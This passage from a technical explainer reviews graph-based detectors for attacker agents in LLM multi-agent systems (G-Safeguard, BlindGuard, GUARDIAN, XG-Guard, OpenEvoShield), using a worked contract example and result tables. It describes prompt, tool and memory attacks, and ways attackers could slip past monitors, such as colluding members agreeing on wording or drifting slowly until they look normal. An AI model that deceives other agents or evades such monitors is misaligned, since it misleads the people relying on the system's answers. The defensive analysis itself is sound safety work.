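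The network then updates every member's vector in a series of layers. Starting from $h_i^{(0)} = x_i^{(t)}$, layer $l$ computes

$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{COMB}\left(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \mathrm{AGGR}\left\{\psi\left(h_j^{(l-1)}, e_{j\to i}^{(t)}\right) : M_{ij} = 1\right\}\right).$$

From the inside out, $\psi$ joins a neighbor's vector to the features of the messages that it sent, AGGR pools the results from all neighbors, and COMB merges the pool with the member's own vector. After the last layer, $L$, a scoring function $f_\theta$ turns the vector into one number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1:

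$$p_i = \sigma\left(f_\theta(h_i^{(L)})\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

We can apply these steps to the contract example, using simple averages in place of the learned functions. As before, the vector for "90" is (4, 3) and the vector for "30" is (3, 4). A member's vector is the average of its replies so far, and an edge's vector is the average of the messages sent along it. C answered 90 and then 30, so after round two its vector and that of the edge from C to B are both (3.5, 3.5). D answered 30 twice, so its vector stays at (3, 4).

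Suppose $\psi$ averages the neighbor's vector with the edge's vector, and we use the same half-and-half mixing as before. After round two, C receives (4, 3) from B and (3, 4) from D. These average (3.5, 3.5), so C's vector doesn't change. D receives (3.5, 3.5) from C, and its vector becomes (3.25, 3.75). To compute the score, we subtract the first number from the second, multiply by four, and apply $\sigma$. For D, this gives $\sigma(4 \times 0.5) = \sigma(2)$, or about 0.88.

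| Member | Vector after round one | Score | Vector after round two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 0.02 | (4, 3) | 0.02 |
| B | (4, 3) | 0.02 | (3.875, 3.125) | 0.05 |
| C | (3.75, 3.25) | 0.12 | (3.5, 3.5) | 0.50 |
| D | (3.5, 3.5) | 0.50 | (3.25, 3.75) | 0.88 |

G-Safeguard repeats the calculation at the end of every round and cuts the outgoing edges of any member it flags. With a flagging threshold of 0.45, the company would flag D after round one, before C had read D's answer. With a threshold of 0.6, it would flag D only after round two, when C had already changed its answer. In a real system, however, the company would also flag more honest members at the lower threshold.

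The example is unrealistic because its scoring function treats "30" as the suspicious answer, whereas a real detector isn't given the correct notice period. It has to learn some other feature that attackers share, perhaps the way they argue, and whether it learns the right one depends on its training examples.

### Training on conversations with known attackers

Training adjusts all the learned functions to reduce the cross-entropy loss. If $y_i$ is 1 for an attacker and 0 for any other member, the loss for one member is

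$$\ell_i = -\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right].$$

The loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. After round two in the example, the loss is 0.13 for D, 0.05 for B and 0.02 for A. If D had scored 0.05, its loss would have been 3.0. The training loss is the average over members and rounds.

C's label is less obvious. Its score is 0.50, so its loss is 0.69 with either label, but training lowers the score if the label is 0 and raises it if the label is 1. A label of 0 teaches the detector to separate attackers from the members they have misled, while a label of 1 teaches it to flag anyone who spreads the false answer. Wang and colleagues define the set of attacked members so that it grows as the false content spreads, which suggests a label of 1, but their training data begin with members that they made into attackers themselves. A company that labels its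 own conversations should choose one rule and write it down, because the choice determines what an alarm means.

To build the training set, Wang and colleagues generated random topologies with 20% to 100% of the possible edges. They combined these with questions on common sense (CSQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and school math (GSM8K), and randomly selected 800 of the combinations. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents then held the conversations. Some agents had instructions to mislead the others, so the researchers knew each agent's label without reading the messages.

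On CSQA and MMLU, attackers were instructed to argue for a given answer and persuade the rest of the group. On GSM8K, they were instructed to contradict the others even when the others were right. The researchers also built tool attacks, in which an attacker passed on an instruction hidden in a tool's output, and memory attacks, in which the attacker argued from false material in its context.

Because of these instructions, an attacker told to persuade may write differently from an agent told to cooperate, and the detector could learn to recognize persuasion rather than deception. It might then flag an honest member that argues hard for a correct minority view, and miss an attacker that states a false figure once and says no more. Wang and colleagues did not test for this. The company could do so by including honest members told to argue forcefully.

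### Results on other models and larger groups

Wang and colleagues tested the detector on groups built from five models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. All five date from 2024, so the figures show how the method worked then, but they are a poor guide to how often these attacks succeed against current models.

The table shows some of the results for a star topology. The attack success rate here is a percentage of all members, including the attackers and any honest members that were wrong from the start.

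| Attack | Model | First answers | After three rounds | With G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (CSQA) | GPT-4o-mini | 29.06 | 48.75 | 29.06 |
| Prompt (CSQA) | DeepSeek-V3 | 24.68 | 74.37 | 29.06 |
| Tool | GPT-4o-mini | 2.67 | 40.18 | 3.57 |
| Tool | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.67 | 16.67 | 25.00 |
| Memory | Llama 3.1 70B | 8.54 | 50.61 | 20.22 |
| Memory | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11.70 | 47.20 | 36.16 |

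In the successful cases, the defense kept the rate near its starting point. For GPT-4o-mini on CSQA, the rate was exactly the same after three rounds as before the discussion. G-Safeguard stopped the false answers from spreading but did not correct the agents that were wrong at the start. The DeepSeek-V3 result is the most encouraging for transfer, because the detector had trained only on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents.

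On GSM8K, attackers who contradicted a correct calculation often persuaded few agents, even without the defense. With Claude 3.5 Haiku agents connected in a star, 5.83% were wrong after three rounds without G-Safeguard and 5.00% were wrong with it. This test therefore provides little evidence about the detector.

Wang and colleagues also report that, in the memory attack, the detector recognized attackers more accurately in groups of Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku than in groups of GPT-4o-mini. It was less accurate on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, though most of those results were still above 75%. In CAMEL, a framework where agents have different roles, its accuracy was above 80% on CSQA and MMLU.

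These percentages are hard to interpret without a separate false-alarm rate. If one member in eight is an attacker and accuracy counts every member, a detector that never flags anyone scores 87.5%. If accuracy counts only the attackers, 75% means the detector misses one in four. Recognizing attackers well also did not guarantee protection. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the models on which the detector recognized memory attackers best, yet 36.16% of its members in the star still gave bad outputs after three rounds.

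The detector can run on groups of different sizes because it applies the same learned functions to every member. Wang and colleagues trained it on groups of eight and then used it without retraining on groups of up to 80. The table gives the attack success rate after three rounds.

| Members | Without G-Safeguard | With G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.93% | 0% |
| 35 | 26.66% | 3.04% |
| 50 | 23.00% | 3.50% |
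| 65 | 50.77% | 11.54% |
| 80 | 22.81% | 2.19% |

With 65 members, the rate fell by 39.23 percentage points, the largest drop in the table. This group also started out worse than the others, with 9.62% of members giving bad answers before any discussion in the undefended run and 6.92% in the defended one. The rates do not rise steadily with group size, so other factors, such as the topology or questions, probably explain much of the difference between rows. The defense worked at every size, which is good evidence that a builder can train on small groups when the attacks stay similar.

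### Where G-Safeguard failed

In all four topologies, tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded more often with the defense on. The success rate rose from 20.83% to 29.16% in a chain, from 25.86% to 29.31% in a tree, from 16.67% to 25.00% in a star and from 17.50% to 24.16% in a random graph. The star's rates are consistent with 20 and 30 bad outputs out of 120, a difference that on its own could be partly chance, but chance is less likely to explain an increase in all four topologies.

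Wang and colleagues conclude that G-Safeguard protects effectively in all their scenarios, but these results contradict that. One possible explanation is that the detector flagged honest members and cut them off, so the others no longer received their objections. The attack success rates cannot show whether this happened, so a builder would need to log which members the detector flagged in each round and compare them with the true attackers.

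Like Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 was an exception. In a tree, its rate rose from 47.37% to 50.87% with the defense. In a chain, the paper's main results give 42.67% both with and without the defense, but its appendix gives 50.88% with it. The training conversations came from GPT-4o-mini, and on that model the defense cut tool attacks from 40.18% to 3.57% in a star. The failures may therefore reflect differences in how other models write about tools. Whatever the cause, success on one model's conversations did not reliably predict success on another's.

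Even when the detector correctly identifies an attacker, it may do so too late. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some members have already been compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker. In the contract example, a check after round one could still catch D before C reads D's answer. But if members reply in turn, starting with D, the false answer can reach A before the first check.

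The company could instead run the detector after every message. With four members, the detector would run four times as often and have less text to judge. It would also need training on incomplete rounds, because a graph in which only D and C have sent messages looks different from the finished graphs it was trained on.

### What the labels cost

Attackers are easy to label in an experiment because the researchers choose them, but labelling them in a working system takes much more work. If the company wants to label 200 past conversations with four members and three rounds each, it must make 2,400 judgments. At two minutes each, that takes 80 hours, and two minutes may not be enough to find out whether an amendment exists. Many of the conversations may contain no attack. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *BlindGuard* that real attacks are rare and disguised, which makes well-labelled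 attackers hard to collect.

Zavrak trained a graph neural network on different shares of the training labels in RAS-Eval, a set of 4,402 agent sessions, to measure how performance depends on the number of labels.

| Share of labels | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.584 |
| 5% | 0.707 |
| 10% | 0.800 |
| 25% | 0.827 |
| 50% | 0.929 |
| 100% | 0.944 |

Given the size of the dataset, 10% is roughly 350 sessions. Most sessions in this collection were attacks, so a company whose logs contain one attack in a thousand sessions would have to search far more sessions to find as many attacks. Zavrak also tried training the network on unlabeled normal sessions first, but this did not reduce the need for labels. With 10% of the labels, the AUROC was 0.686, compared with 0.800 without the extra step.

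Simulated attacks save money, but they can make a detector look better than it is. In Zavrak's data, all the attacked sessions came from one model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so a detector could score well partly by recognizing that one model's style. The company can avoid this by using the same models in its normal and attacked examples.

How examples are split between training and testing can also inflate a score. When Zavrak split the sessions at random, the detector without text features had an AUROC of 0.898, but this fell to 0.640 when no task appeared in both training and testing. The detector had mostly learned which tools went with which tasks. If the company trains on questions about notice periods, it should test on questions about other topics, such as payment or liability.

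Anyone training a detector should also check whether they need a graph neural network. On the same data, with the text included, Zavrak's best graph network reached 0.917 and a similar network without the graph reached 0.896. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.975 from pooled text embeddings alone. The graphs in this study connected the tool calls of one agent, so the edges may matter more when several agents influence one another. But a simple model takes little compute to train, and a graph detector is worth the extra complexity only if it performs better.

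More labels of the same kind do not solve the problem of unfamiliar attacks. A detector learns whatever separates the attackers in its training set from everyone else, and a new attack may not share that feature. Zavrak's detector was uneven even on attacks it had trained on, catching 86.9% of those that changed both a tool's input and its output, 81.8% of those that changed only the output, and 36.8% of those that changed only the input. Replacing one file path or document number with another barely changes the embedding, just as "30 days" and "90 days" have similar embeddings.

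Miao and colleagues likewise criticize supervised detectors for groups of agents because most learn one kind of malicious behavior and may miss others. Wang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard only on the three kinds of attack for which they had built training data, so their results do not show whether it would detect other kinds. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats G-Safeguard as the upper bound for detectors that learn without labels. That is reasonable when the test attacks resemble the training attacks, but a detector without labels could do better on an attack that was not in G-Safeguard's training data.

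The company can estimate this weakness before it relies on the detector. It trains the detector on prompt and memory attacks and tests it on tool attacks, then repeats this with each of the other two kinds left out of training. If the detector catches 90% of familiar attacks and 40% of those left out, 40% is the better estimate of how often it will catch a new kind of attack.

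## Detecting attacks that no one has labelled

A detector can also learn what ordinary conversations look like and flag whatever departs from them. This approach suits the company with the supply contract, which probably has hundreds of logged conversations and no confirmed attack. It also does not depend on the particular attacks in a training set. But the detector measures how unusual a member is, so it may flag honest members that are merely unusual.

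The company still has to know that its logs contain no attacks. If D had been giving false notice periods for months, the detector would learn to treat them as normal. "Normal" is therefore also a label, but it covers a whole conversation and takes less work to assign. The company could, for example, train the detector only on conversations whose answers its lawyers later confirmed.

### How BlindGuard learns from normal conversations

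BlindGuard, the method of Miao and colleagues, starts by turning each member's reply into an embedding with SentenceBERT, a ready-made model that it leaves unchanged. It then describes the member at three levels: the member's own reply, its neighbors' replies and the replies of the whole system. If $x_i$ is the embedding of member $i$'s reply and $N$ is the number of members, the three levels are

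$$h_i^{s} = x_i, \qquad h_i^{n} = \sum_{j} \hat{A}_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad h_i^{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} x_k.$$

The weights $\hat{A}_{ij}$ divide member $i$'s attention among its neighbors. With equal weights, C and D have these features after round one of the contract example.

| Member | Own reply | Neighbors | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (4, 3) | (3.5, 3.5) | (3.75, 3.25) |
| D | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (3.75, 3.25) |

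The last column is the same for every member, so it cannot separate C from D on its own. It lets the detector compare each reply with those of the whole group, since a reply can match its neighbors' replies and still differ from the group's. A small neural network combines the three lists into one vector, $z_i$, for each member.

To train this network, BlindGuard needs examples of abnormal members, and the logs contain none. It makes its own by choosing some members of a normal conversation at random and adding noise to their embeddings:

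$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \alpha\,\|x_i\|\,\frac{\epsilon_i}{\|\epsilon_i\|}.$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is a random direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the noise, which was 0.8 in the experiments. B's embedding, (4, 3), has length 5, so the noise has length 0.8 × 5 = 4. If the random direction is (−0.6, 0.8), the result is (1.6, 6.2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the original. In embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the original, so the similarity is almost always about $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, which is again 0.78.

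These artificial anomalies are much further from normal than D's lie is. In the same invented example, "30 days" had a similarity of 0.96 with "90 days," which corresponds to a noise strength of only about 0.3. When Miao and colleagues tested several strengths against prompt attacks in randomly connected groups, the AUROC was 52.4% at a strength of 0.03, 72.9% at 0.3, 75.1% at 0.8 and 62.7% at 10. The method therefore tolerates a fairly wide range of strengths. The formula draws the noise's direction at random, so the noise doesn't imitate the way a malicious member lies, although the paper's appendix describes it as "semantics-aware."

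The network then learns from a contrastive loss, which rewards it for placing normal members close together and corrupted members far from them. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between $z_i$ and $z_j$, and let $P_i$ be the other members with the same label as $i$, normal or corrupted. For each $j$ in $P_i$, the loss is

$$\ell_{ij} = -\log\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ij}/\tau} + \sum_{k \notin P_i} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}.$$

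The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and the normal member $i$ has a similarity of 0.9 with one other normal member and 0.5 with one corrupted member. The loss is 0.37. If training lowers the similarity with the corrupted member to −0.5, the loss falls to 0.06.

Miao and colleagues chose a contrastive loss over an ordinary classifier because a classifier trained to recognize the corrupted members might learn to recognize only random noise, and real attackers do not look like random noise.

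### Scoring the odd one out

In use, BlindGuard adds no noise. It gives each member a score equal to its average similarity to all members, with the sign reversed:

$$s(v_i) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \cos(z_i, z_j).$$

Suppose the trained network maps members A, B, C and D to vectors of length 1 at angles of 0, 10, 20 and 120 degrees. The similarity between two members is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

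| Member | Angle | Similarity to A, B, C and D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.00, 0.98, 0.94, −0.50 | −0.61 |
| B | 10° | 0.98, 1.00, 0.98, −0.34 | −0.66 |
| C | 20° | 0.94, 0.98, 1.00, −0.17 | −0.69 |
| D | 120° | −0.50, −0.34, −0.17, 1.00 | 0.00 |

D has by far the highest score, so the detector flags it. The formula counts each member's similarity to itself, which lowers every score by $1/N$, or 0.25 in a group of four and 0.02 in a group of 50. This doesn't change the ranking, but it matters to a company that uses one fixed threshold for groups of different sizes.

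Suppose instead that A, B and C are malicious and D is the only honest member. The vectors and scores are the same, so the detector still flags D. It has no copy of the contract and no other information about who is right.

The method therefore assumes that most members are honest. A simplified case shows how much depends on this. Let $k$ of $N$ members be malicious, and suppose that the malicious members all have the same vector, the honest members all have another, and the similarity between the two vectors is $c$. The malicious members' score exceeds the honest members' score by

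$$\left(1 - \frac{2k}{N}\right)(1-c).$$

With eight members and $c$ at 0.78, the gap is 0.165 for one attacker and 0.055 for three. It disappears at four attackers, and at five the honest members have the higher score. The gap also shrinks as $c$ approaches 1, which is why a lie in otherwise ordinary wording is hard to detect.

Honest members can look more suspicious than malicious ones, even when they are the majority, if they don't sound enough alike. Suppose three malicious members in a group of eight have identical vectors, the five honest members have a similarity of 0.7 to one another, and each honest member has a similarity of 0.6 to each malicious one. Each honest member then scores −0.70 and each malicious member −0.75, where a higher score is more suspicious. Colluding members can exploit this by agreeing on what to say.

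A detector that makes this mistake can be worse than having no detector. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* used DOMINANT, an older method for finding anomalies in graphs, as a baseline. Against memory attacks in a star-shaped network, DOMINANT's AUROC was 27%, well below chance, and the attack success rate rose from 26% without a defense to 49% with DOMINANT. The attackers may have resembled one another more than the honest members did, though the paper does not test this explanation.

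The same arithmetic applies to a member that disagrees with the others because it is right. Suppose an amendment really did change the notice period to 30 days, and only D found it. D's reply would still differ from the other three, so the detector would flag it. A majority vote would also go against D, but in a discussion D could show the others the amendment. D would lose that chance if the company cut it off after round one. In Anthropic's test groups, too, individual members held the decisive facts.

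A specialist has the opposite problem, because its replies are unusual in every conversation. If A, B and C discuss notice periods in prose and D writes code to calculate dates, D may have the highest score every time. Training on conversations from the company's own system should help, since the contrastive loss pulls all normal members together regardless of role. The company can also compare each member's score with that member's usual score in clean conversations. If D normally scores about 0.00, another 0.00 should not raise an alarm. This adjustment doesn't help with a lone dissenter, whose reply is also unusual for that member.

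Miao and colleagues examined a question about the chance that a student would have to hand in homework. They found that BlindGuard flagged honest members that used a different format or added their own assumptions. It also missed malicious members that stayed on topic and raised plausible complications, such as the possibility that a substitute teacher would still collect the work.

### BlindGuard against supervised detection

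Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on groups of GPT-4o-mini agents with the same three kinds of attack used for G-Safeguard, the supervised detector. The table averages their published results over four topologies. InjecAgent and PoisonRAG are test sets for tool and memory attacks, respectively, and the success rates are percentages measured after three rounds.

| Attack | AUROC, BlindGuard | AUROC, G-Safeguard | Success, no defense | Success, BlindGuard | Success, G-Safeguard |
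|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (CSQA) | 78.9 | 99.7 | 41.9 | 24.9 | 19.1 |
| Prompt (MMLU) | 85.2 | 98.9 | 37.6 | 21.8 | 18.5 |
| Prompt (GSM8K) | 68.7 | 98.7 | 11.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Tool (InjecAgent) | 86.3 | 99.6 | 44.1 | 14.8 | 6.8 |
| Memory (PoisonRAG) | 82.7 | 99.7 | 22.8 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| Memory (CSQA) | 74.7 | 95.1 | 24.8 | 8.2 | 5.3 |

BlindGuard prevented much of the damage without labelled attacks, but labels clearly helped when the test attacks resembled the training attacks. Miao and colleagues say that BlindGuard's AUROC was above 80% in most cases, but their main results show this in 11 of 24 cases.

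However, BlindGuard did better than G-Safeguard on an attack that was missing from G-Safeguard's training data. When Miao and colleagues trained on the prompt-attack data and tested on memory attacks, G-Safeguard's AUROC fell to 60–64%, while BlindGuard's was 73–79%. Attacks also succeeded less often with BlindGuard in three of the four topologies, and equally often in the fourth. This is the best evidence for learning without labels, although it comes from only one pair of attacks.

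Every attacked group in the test had exactly three attackers, and BlindGuard always flagged the three members with the highest scores. A company would not know how many attackers to flag. The published percentages are consistent with groups of eight and an AUROC calculated from these flags rather than from the scores. If that is right, an AUROC of 80% means BlindGuard caught 75% of the attackers and flagged 15% of the honest members.

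Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, which does not require knowing the number of attackers. Against prompt attacks, the results were usually close to those with three flags. Against memory attacks, the success rate rose from 8.67% to 15.00% in a random topology and from 9.33% to 15.67% in a star.

Flagging the wrong member can also lower the attack success rate. In one star-shaped network, BlindGuard flagged the honest hub and missed the attacker at the edge. The outer members could reach one another only through the hub, so cutting off its messages stopped the false answer from spreading, along with all other communication between them. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that the detector found the right member.

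On questions without an attack, BlindGuard left accuracy unchanged in seven of eight settings and lowered it from 90.0% to 88.3% in the eighth, a difference of one question in 60. This suggests that it does little harm on simple questions. The undefended groups already answered 90–100% of these questions correctly, so most members probably had the right answer and losing a few members made little difference. The test is weaker evidence about groups that depend on one member's knowledge.

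Training improved detection less than one might expect. Miao and colleagues also applied the same score directly to the SentenceBERT embeddings, without training a network. Averaged over the four topologies, this untrained version had an AUROC of 69.8% for prompt attacks on CSQA, compared with 78.9% for the full method, and 72.6% for memory attacks, compared with 74.7%. In the random topology, it detected prompt attacks better than the full method, at 77.8% compared with 75.1%. A company can try the untrained version first, since it needs no training data and only a few lines of code.

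BlindGuard also adds little running time, because the language models' replies take up most of it. A three-round conversation took 0.53 minutes without BlindGuard and 0.56 with it. It also worked in larger groups. In a memory attack on 50 agents, the attack success rate after three rounds was 3.76% with BlindGuard and 20.92% without a defense.

Evidence from other researchers is more modest. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) tested BlindGuard in a recommendation system built from agents and found that it moderately reduced contamination among user-side agents in most settings. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, argue that most existing defenses rely on attacks being explicit in the text of a message, and so have trouble with stealthy ones. Their detector examines the internal states of locally run models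 and needs no interaction graph. Against stealthy attacks on members that replied simultaneously, its F1 score was 0.22 higher than that of graph-based detectors. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attackers caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

### GUARDIAN: using earlier rounds as the standard

BlindGuard compares a member's reply with the other replies in the conversation. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) also uses the conversation's history. Its graph has a separate node for each member in each round, and its edges run from the replies in one round to the members that receive them in the next. In the contract example, C in round one and C in round two are different nodes, so the graph includes the change from 90 to 30.

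GUARDIAN compresses this graph into a short summary. One network summarizes each round, and another combines the rounds, giving more weight to those that help most. Two decoders then use the summary to reconstruct the latest round's edges and the embeddings of its replies. Compression should keep the regular patterns and lose the exceptions, so an unusual reply should be reconstructed with a large error. An extra term in the training loss penalizes summaries that keep too much detail.

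Suppose GUARDIAN reconstructs every reply as (3.9, 3.1). The squared error is 0.02 for a member at (4, 3) and 1.62 for D at (3, 4). If D also wrote directly to A, which the chain does not normally allow, the error in reconstructing the edges would add to D's score. GUARDIAN removes the member with the highest score before the next round.

GUARDIAN trains during the conversation. In each round, it learns from the current and earlier rounds, excluding members it has already removed, so the company needs no archive of normal conversations. The weakness is that an attack can begin in round one. If C repeats D's answer before GUARDIAN has learned much, "30 days" already makes up half of the evidence about what is normal.

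Zhou and colleagues tested groups of four agents in which one agent was malicious from the first round. The table shows the accuracy of the final answer with GPT-4o. MATH contains competition maths problems, and FEVER contains claims to check against evidence. DyLAN selects which agents take part and stops when they agree, but it is not designed to detect attacks.

| Method | MMLU | MATH | FEVER |
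|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.2 | 45.2 | 22.2 |
| DyLAN | 80.1 | 70.3 | 37.3 |
| GUARDIAN, current round only | 80.5 | 71.3 | 38.5 |
| GUARDIAN with history | 81.5 | 72.1 | 39.4 |

GUARDIAN did much better than ordinary debate but only one or two points better than DyLAN. Most of the improvement may come from dropping members and stopping early rather than from identifying the attacker. The tests used 100 questions three times, and at 80% accuracy, 300 independent answers have a standard error of about 2.3 points, which is larger than GUARDIAN's lead over DyLAN. With GPT-3.5, that lead was larger, at 8.6 points on MATH.

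The history added about one point in this table, but it sometimes lowered accuracy in larger groups. In a separate test on MATH, where the errors came from the agents' own hallucinations, the accuracy of the version with history fell from 56.2% with four agents to 45.5% with seven. The version that used only the current round improved from 49.3% to 53.2%. These figures do not fit Zhou and colleagues' description of GUARDIAN's performance as consistent across group sizes.

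The GUARDIAN paper also reports how often the member GUARDIAN removed was at fault, counting early rounds more heavily. The rate ranged from 67% to 95% across datasets and types of error. Removing a member that hallucinated counts as a correct detection, so these rates don't measure how well GUARDIAN finds attackers specifically.

In one example, four agents disagreed, and GUARDIAN removed a malicious one. The other three still disagreed, so it removed one that had hallucinated. The last two agreed on the right answer. The same procedure would also remove an agent when four honest agents disagreed, and it would be likely to pick a lone dissenter even if that agent was correct. Removing agents does save money, however. With GPT-4o on MMLU, the attacked groups averaged 4.17 model calls per question, compared with 8 for ordinary debate.

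### XG-Guard: evidence from individual words

One embedding for a whole reply can hide a harmful phrase in an otherwise ordinary paragraph. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* therefore proposes XG-Guard, which computes a vector for every token as well as one for the whole reply. At both levels, it mixes in information from the member's neighbors and then adds the original vector back. This counteracts the smoothing in a plain graph network, which moved D's vector halfway toward the others' in a single layer.

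XG-Guard next averages the members' vectors to find the theme of the current conversation. Each member gets a score for how far its reply is from the theme, and another for how far its tokens are on average. If $\hat{s}^{s}$ and $\hat{s}^{t}$ are these reply and token scores after rescaling, the final score is

$$s = \hat{s}^{s} + \mathrm{Cov}(\hat{s}^{s}, \hat{s}^{t})\,\hat{s}^{t}.$$

The covariance is positive when members with high scores at one level tend to have high scores at the other, and negative when they tend to have low ones. Suppose A, B, C and D have reply scores of −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, and token scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The covariance is −0.75. D's final score is 1.5 + (−0.75)(−1.5), or about 2.6, and the others score about −0.9. The negative covariance reverses the sign of the token scores, so they count against D.

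This reversal helps when a few strange words have pulled the theme toward the attacker, but it also prevents the token scores from correcting a mistake at the reply level. If the reply scores wrongly point to an honest member and the token scores point to the attacker, the formula reverses the token scores and makes the wrong answer look more certain.

During training, XG-Guard compares each member with the theme of its own conversation and with the theme of another conversation chosen at random. It learns to give a low score when the member and theme come from the same conversation and a high score when they don't. This prepares it well to detect replies that go off topic, but D's false notice period is on the same topic as the correct one.

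XG-Guard nevertheless performed much better than BlindGuard. In new tests with the same kinds of attack, its AUROC ranged from 87% to nearly 100%. Averaged over the four topologies, its AUROC was 89.7% for prompt attacks on CSQA and 99.2% for tool attacks, compared with 77.9% and 85.8% for BlindGuard. After three rounds, the success rate of tool attacks was 7.3% with XG-Guard, 15.0% with BlindGuard and 7.2% with G-Safeguard. The better detection made less difference for prompt attacks on CSQA, which had success rates of 22.5% with XG-Guard and 24.3% with BlindGuard.

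Removing the token scores lowered the AUROC for tool attacks in a tree from 99.6% to 90.7%. Keeping them but taking a simple average of the two levels lowered it to 48.3%, which is about chance, so the token scores helped only when they were combined in a suitable way.

XG-Guard may perform less well in practice than in its tests. It shares several authors with BlindGuard and uses the same test design, with exactly three attackers and three flags. The researchers also used different training settings for different test sets. For example, the learning rate for memory attacks on CSQA was a tenth of that for the others. If they chose these settings by looking at results on attacks, the method benefited indirectly from labels, and a company with no known attacks could not tune it the same way.

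XG-Guard's explanation is a copy of the reply with an anomaly score for each token. In the published examples, high scores fell on phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details." Some also fell on punctuation, because the embedding model mixes information from nearby words into each token's vector. A reviewer could use the scores to decide which part of a long message to check. An explanation of D's reply might highlight "amendment," but the reviewer would still have to check whether the amendment exists. The high score on "should be accepted as accurate" suggests that XG-Guard may react to persuasive wording, a risk it shares with G-Safeguard.

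### OpenEvoShield: updating the detector

A detector that worked well at first can become outdated. For example, the company might give B a new search tool, which would change B's normal replies. *OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed to track changes in both normal behavior and attacks. It updates its attack detectors quickly, because an attacker can change tactics at once, but it updates its description of normal behavior slowly, so that an attack does not quickly become part of that description.

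The description of normal behavior is a region around the average of past normal conversations, sized to contain 95% of them. After each round, the center moves a little toward the latest conversation:

$$\mu^{(t)} = (1-a)\,\mu^{(t-1)} + a\,z^{(t)}.$$

Here $z^{(t)}$ represents the conversation in round $t$, and $a$ is the update rate. In this paper, a round is one step in the system's operation, not a turn in a conversation. The rate was 0.0001 when behavior was stable and rose when the system detected a change, to a published peak of 0.00038. Even at that rate, the center would move less than 4% of the way to a new normal in 100 rounds. This is hard to reconcile with a case study in which the region adapts to new tools within about five rounds, unless the program makes many updates per round.

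To detect attacks, OpenEvoShield classifies the conversation with three graph networks, with a penalty for forgetting earlier attacks. Another component, meant to recognize unfamiliar attacks, gives the conversation an energy of $-\log\sum_c e^{f_c}$, where $f_c$ measures how well the conversation matches known attack type $c$. With two known types, matches of 4 and 0 give an energy of −4.0, while matches of 0 and 0 give −0.7. OpenEvoShield labels a conversation "unknown" if its energy is above a threshold. A normal conversation doesn't match any known attack either, and it is unclear from the published procedure how OpenEvoShield avoids labelling it "unknown" too.

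OpenEvoShield needs labelled data. Zhang and colleagues trained one component on 1,000 normal and 1,000 attacked histories, and the graph networks learn from the correct answer after every round. In a working system, someone would have to supply those answers, probably after an investigation.

The test ran for 100 rounds with Gemini 1.5 Flash-Lite. In the first 30 rounds, attacks and normal behavior stayed the same. In the next 40, a new variant of attack appeared every five rounds while normal behavior shifted. The last 30 used kinds of attack that the system had not trained on. OpenEvoShield detected 61.8% of these new attacks and flagged 4.8% of honest members, while GUARDIAN detected 4.8% of the attacks and flagged 9.2% of honest members. OpenEvoShield did best on attacks that flooded a member's memory (71.5%) and worst on attacks adapted from another kind of task (52.2%).

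The real gap in detection is probably smaller than the gap between these figures. When Zhang and colleagues removed the component that labels attacks "unknown," detection of new attacks fell to zero, but the rate of successful defense fell only from 83.5% to 77.8%. The detection figure therefore appears to count only attacks labelled "unknown," a label GUARDIAN was not designed to assign. The researchers also trained GUARDIAN once and left it fixed, whereas the original GUARDIAN keeps learning during each conversation.

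The attack success rates are a fairer comparison. In the last phase, prompt attacks on CSQA succeeded 73.8% of the time without a defense, 58.3% with GUARDIAN and 28.5% with OpenEvoShield. With a simpler method that kept learning at one fixed rate, they succeeded 40.5% of the time. Much of the benefit therefore came from continued training with correct labels.

The paper has other inconsistencies. Its loss function requires one energy limit to be lower than the other, but the published settings reverse them, and its checklist describes a different system, called PropGuard. An independent team should reproduce the results before a company relies on them. Zhang and colleagues did not test attackers who know how the detector works. Such an attacker could change its behavior gradually, so that the slow updates lead the detector to classify it as normal.

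### Choosing among the four methods

| Method | Data needed | Reported cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlindGuard | Normal conversations | 0.03 extra minutes per three-round conversation | Flags honest members with an unusual style and misses lies that stay on topic |
| GUARDIAN | Earlier rounds of the same conversation | Training during the conversation, but about half the model calls of a debate | Removes honest dissenters and may learn an early attack as normal |
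| XG-Guard | Normal conversations on varied subjects | A vector for every token; no running time reported | Highlights punctuation and can reinforce a mistake made at the reply level |
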